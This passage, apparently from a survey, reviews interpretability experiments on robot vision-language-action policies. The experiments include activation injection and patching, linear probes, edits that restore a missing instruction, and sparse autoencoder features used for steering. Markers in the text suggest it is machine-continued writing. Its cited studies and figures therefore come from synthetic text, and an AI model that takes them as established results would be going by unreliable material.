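If the noise is the same in both runs, the model outputs exactly the recorded movement, which Grant and colleagues confirmed in simulation. They also reused the recorded noise on the real arm, so in those trials the arm was in effect replaying the commands of an earlier run. Sending it those commands directly would have moved it to the same empty spot. The 50 out of 50 result therefore follows from where they injected the activations and doesn't show how π0.5 represents a task.

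The simulated tests used new noise each time. In two examples, this changed the movement by 2.18 and 3.73, while the movement was only 1.03 long. Noise of that size could ruin most tasks, so the near-zero success on task B is weak evidence too. The override rate is less affected because the noise has no preferred direction.

An experiment with partial injection also fits the simpler explanation. Grant and colleagues mixed recorded and current activations at both layers and counted the episodes that followed task A.

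| Share of recorded activations in the mix | Episodes that followed A | Episodes that completed B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| 0.25 | 4 of 35 | 19 of 35 |
| 0.5 | 34 of 35 | 3 of 35 |
| 0.75 | 35 of 35 | 5 of 35 |
| 1 | 35 of 35 | 4 of 35 |

The sharp change between 0.25 and 0.5 might mean that the recording triggers a programme, but it could also occur if the model averaged two movements. The researchers mix in the recording twice, the second time after layer 17 has added its output to the already mixed vector. If layer 17 adds little of its own, the recording's total weight is 1 − 0.75², or 44 percent, in the second row and 1 − 0.5², or 75 percent, in the third. On that assumption, the arm follows whichever task has more than half the weight, as it would with averaging.

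Injecting at an early layer of the expert would be more informative, because the later layers could still combine the recorded activations with the new image. Grant and colleagues did inject at earlier layers of OpenVLA-OFT, but all of that model's tokens pass through a single network. Replacing a layer's full output therefore also replaces everything the network has computed from the new image up to that point.

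Only runs without injection can show whether the policy moves to fixed coordinates, and their results are mixed. On the real arm, the normal policy found the displaced object, so its movements were not tied to the recorded position. In LIBERO, π0.5 failed all 25 attempts at one task from one range of starting layouts but succeeded in 23 and 20 of 25 from the neighbouring ranges. Grant and colleagues also cite tests in which π0.5's success rate fell from over 90 percent to between 8 and 38 percent after objects moved. The target replacement experiments, in which most models reached for an object's old location, are stronger evidence because they recorded where the gripper closed.

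### Prompts that probes can read and robots can ignore

Grant and colleagues report that linear probes on late layers identified the type of prompt with over 99 percent accuracy in all five VLA models. The types included the correct instruction, an empty one, a negated one and one that named another object. As with the instructed object, a probe can do this by detecting the prompt's words in the activations.

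The models' use of the prompt depended on the suite. These are the success rates with the correct instruction and with none:

| Model | Object, correct | Object, empty | Goal, correct | Goal, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |

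SmolVLA fell from 89.2 percent to zero on LIBERO-Object. This matches the earlier finding that models need language most when every task has the same scene. π0.5 fell to 31.6 percent, but this may be because an empty prompt is too unlike its training data. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, it did almost as well as usual with random nouns, so the fall does not show that it uses the object's name to find the object. It also ignored negation, doing the task in 29 of 30 episodes when the instruction was "do not" followed by the task.

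The claim about language has weakened over time. In the abstract of a workshop version with three models and about 25,000 rollouts, Grant and colleagues wrote that "vision completely dominates language" and that success without a prompt matched the baseline. On LIBERO-Goal, the larger study contradicts this for every model in the table.

Grant and colleagues used other probes to compare the backbone with the action expert. In SmolVLA, they probed for the state of the robot and its surroundings, then divided each probe's R² by that of an oracle. The ratio was 0.58 for the expert and 0.13 for the backbone, which they take as a sign that the expert stores the coordinates. However, the label "h=10" in their results suggests that the probes predicted the state ten steps ahead. If so, the expert has a natural advantage, because it computes the movements that lead to that state. In π0.5, the probes'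 accuracy at identifying the goal differed modestly, reaching 76.4 percent in the backbone and ending at 62.6 percent in the expert.

### Restoring a missing instruction

The best evidence that the backbone's goal information matters comes from editing its activations. Grant and colleagues recorded these activations with the true instruction and with filler, a string of words such as "the" and "of" with the same number of tokens, and calculated the difference. Then they gave the robot only the filler and added this difference at the instruction tokens of one layer. In X-VLA, information from the instruction also spreads into the image tokens, so they had to edit those as well.

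| Model | Filler only | Filler with edit | Filler with random edit | True instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 12 of 150 | 113 of 150 | 6 of 150 | 139 of 150 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3 of 100 | 93 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 91 of 100 |
| X-VLA | 2 of 90 | 50 of 90 | 3 of 90 | 86 of 90 |
| SmolVLA | 0 of 50 | 26 of 50 | 0 of 150 | 46 of 50 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

The edit restored the chosen task in four of the five models. An edit made from another task's instruction did not, so the effect depended on the right goal. In π0.5, adding the same direction at every instruction token was enough to restore the task. In SmolVLA, a single direction failed in all 150 episodes, and each position needed its own vector.

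These results support a causal role for the edited activations, but it remains unclear how abstract the goal representation is. In π0.5, the edit worked at layers 2 and 5 but not at 9 and 13. At such early layers, it may do little more than restore the missing words. Grant and colleagues also computed the edit from the same scene, for a task the robot could already do, and did not test it against a competing instruction.

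### Corrupting the instruction and repairing one layer

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, used a milder form of replacement to find where language enters the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from LIBERO-Long demonstrations and changed the instruction in five ways, using synonyms, more general words ("fruit" for "apple"), opposite directions, objects absent from the scene, or no text.

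For each change, they ran the model with the original and the corrupted instruction. They then repeated the corrupted run with the original activations restored at the attention output of one layer:

effect = error after the repair − error before the repair

The error is the difference between the direction of change the model predicts for its planned movement and the direction that leads to the demonstrated movement. A negative effect means that restoring the layer brought the prediction closer to the demonstration.

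Both models reacted little when the instruction used synonyms, general words or the names of absent objects, and strongly when it was empty or gave the opposite direction. This agrees with Jiang and colleagues' action lens, where nouns for absent objects also had the smallest effect. This behaviour may be appropriate, because changing "left plate" to "right plate" should change the robot's movement, whereas no movement can fetch an absent object.

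In GR00T, the effects were largest in the early layers and rose and fell with the layers that attend to the backbone. In π0.5, they appeared in the earliest layers and some later ones. The map for π0.5 is less reliable because Wulff and Cangelosi estimated most effects from gradients, a faster method called attribution patching, and replaced activations only at selected layers. The two methods agreed closely for GR00T (a correlation of 0.946) but not for π0.5 (0.089). For opposite directions in π0.5, the estimate was slightly positive at several layers where actual replacement had a strongly negative effect.

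The experiment used recorded data, with no robot or simulator responding to the outputs. It shows that the wording changes the computed movement, but not whether the arm would end up at a different object. Wulff and Cangelosi therefore regard their results as compatible with those of Grant and colleagues, since an instruction can alter the computation without changing whether the task succeeds.

### What averaging removes

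Many of the probes in earlier sections read an average over tokens. Grant and colleagues tested what a policy loses when it has to work with such an average. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that describe an activation vector h as a combination of a few features from a large set:

z = TopK(W(h − b)), ĥ = Wᵀz + b

Each row of W is one feature's direction in activation space, and b is an offset. TopK keeps the 64 largest values and sets the others to zero, so z lists the active features and their strengths. Training adjusts W and b until the reconstruction ĥ is close to h.

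They trained one set of autoencoders on individual tokens and another on the average of all tokens in the action pathway. Then they ran the robots with the autoencoders' reconstructions in place of the original activations. With the second set, every token received the same vector.

| Model | Success without replacement | Separate tokens | Averaged tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
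| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |

The collapse in π0.5 is easy to understand. Its 50 action tokens stand for 50 successive moments of the planned movement. Write the vector for moment i as

hᵢ = m + dᵢ

where m is the average and dᵢ is what distinguishes that moment. Averaging keeps m and removes every dᵢ. If the gripper should open until moment 20 and then close, the average no longer contains the change. The autoencoder can reconstruct m almost perfectly, and the robot will still fail.

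A probe on the average can likewise find any fact that m contains, but what it reads is not all that the policy needs.

The 3.3 percent figure comes from averaging tokens in π0.5's action expert, whereas Buurmeijer and colleagues and Bhardwaj and colleagues averaged them in the backbone. Grant and colleagues also tested the backbone, on LIBERO-Object. Averaging reduced success to zero at layers 0 to 12 and to 5 percent at layer 13, but left it at 60 to 85 percent at layers 14 to 17. They suggest that averaging does less harm in the late layers because activations there vary less from token to token. Another reason is that the action expert has already drawn on the earlier layers by then, and π0.5 doesn't use the output of the backbone's last layer.

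Three of the five models tolerated averaging in their action pathways, although for SmolVLA the test again replaced only the output of the feed-forward blocks. X-VLA did better with averaged tokens. But when Grant and colleagues passed the instruction edit through autoencoders in the language pathways of X-VLA and GR00T, the edit worked only with separate tokens. The effect of averaging therefore depends on the information being averaged as well as the model.

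The collapse also disappeared in single tests of OpenVLA-OFT, GR00T and X-VLA when the researchers kept the original activations and added only the autoencoder's edit to them. OpenVLA-OFT's success rose from 0 to 73.3 percent. This method is useful for steering, but the result does not show that the average is sufficient, because the original tokens are still there. The researchers did not try the method with π0.5.

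### Finding features without labels

A linear probe can find only what researchers have thought to label. On their project page, Swann and colleagues call probes an excellent choice when labels exist and recommend sparse autoencoders for exploration. An autoencoder learns features without labels, and researchers then look for what the inputs that activate each feature have in common. A feature may not correspond to a single human concept.

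In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on π0.5 and OpenVLA. They inspected 120 randomly chosen features and matched 95 of them to a recognisable event or visual state. In π0.5, feature 128 is active when the hand is above an object before a grasp, and feature 1902 is active while the arm carries an object to its destination.

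Most features were much narrower. Swann and colleagues labelled 30 features by hand as general or memorised, then trained a classifier to sort the rest by how often, how strongly and for how long they were active.

| Model and data | Active features | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 on LIBERO, backbone layer 5 | 2,044 | 32 | 98.4% |
| π0.5 on DROID, backbone layer 5 | 2,046 | 104 | 94.9% |
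| OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal, layer 8 | 1,775 | 8 | 99.5% |

The exact percentages depend on a classifier with very few examples. It classed one feature as memorised even though that feature was active at the start of 73 percent of LIBERO episodes, probably because the feature encodes the arm's starting pose. The comparison between datasets is more informative. DROID has far more varied tasks and scenes than LIBERO, and a larger share of the DROID features were general.

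Steering partly supported the labels. When Swann and colleagues strengthened feature 128, the arm hovered over the object without picking it up. When they strengthened feature 1902, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, once pushing the basket aside. They tried each feature on three tasks. However, many features with a clear meaning had little or no predictable effect on the robot. Most of their autoencoders used averaged tokens, so they may have missed features that appear only in particular tokens.

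Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, use the robot's behaviour to select features. A program finds the turning points in the hand's path and groups similar ones, such as moments when the hand reaches the bowl. It then ranks features by whether their activity spikes, rises or falls at these events. Unlike Grant and colleagues, who lost some success even with separate tokens, they could replace π0.5's activations with reconstructions at any tested layer and keep success above 95 percent. In OpenVLA, where a small error can push an action token into a different bin, the same replacement cut success from 68.0 percent to 34.8 percent at the last layer and almost to zero at earlier ones.

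Jin and colleagues then switched off one feature at a time and left the rest of the activation unchanged. In OpenVLA's last layer, switching off a top-ranked feature lowered success by 19.2 percentage points on average, while switching off a random one made no difference. In π0.5's backbone, the average drop was at most 2.8 points under every ranking. In π0.5's action expert, switching off a single top-ranked feature brought success close to zero at most layers, but so did switching off a feature chosen only because it was strongly active.

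The OpenVLA result shows that timing can help find features that matter to a policy, but not what those features represent. Switching off a feature selected for one task harmed other tasks about as much, so many of the features probably serve movements that the tasks share. Jin and colleagues also made π0.5 lift a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher, with success in all 30 trials, by strengthening a single action-expert feature from the random sample they had drawn for comparison.
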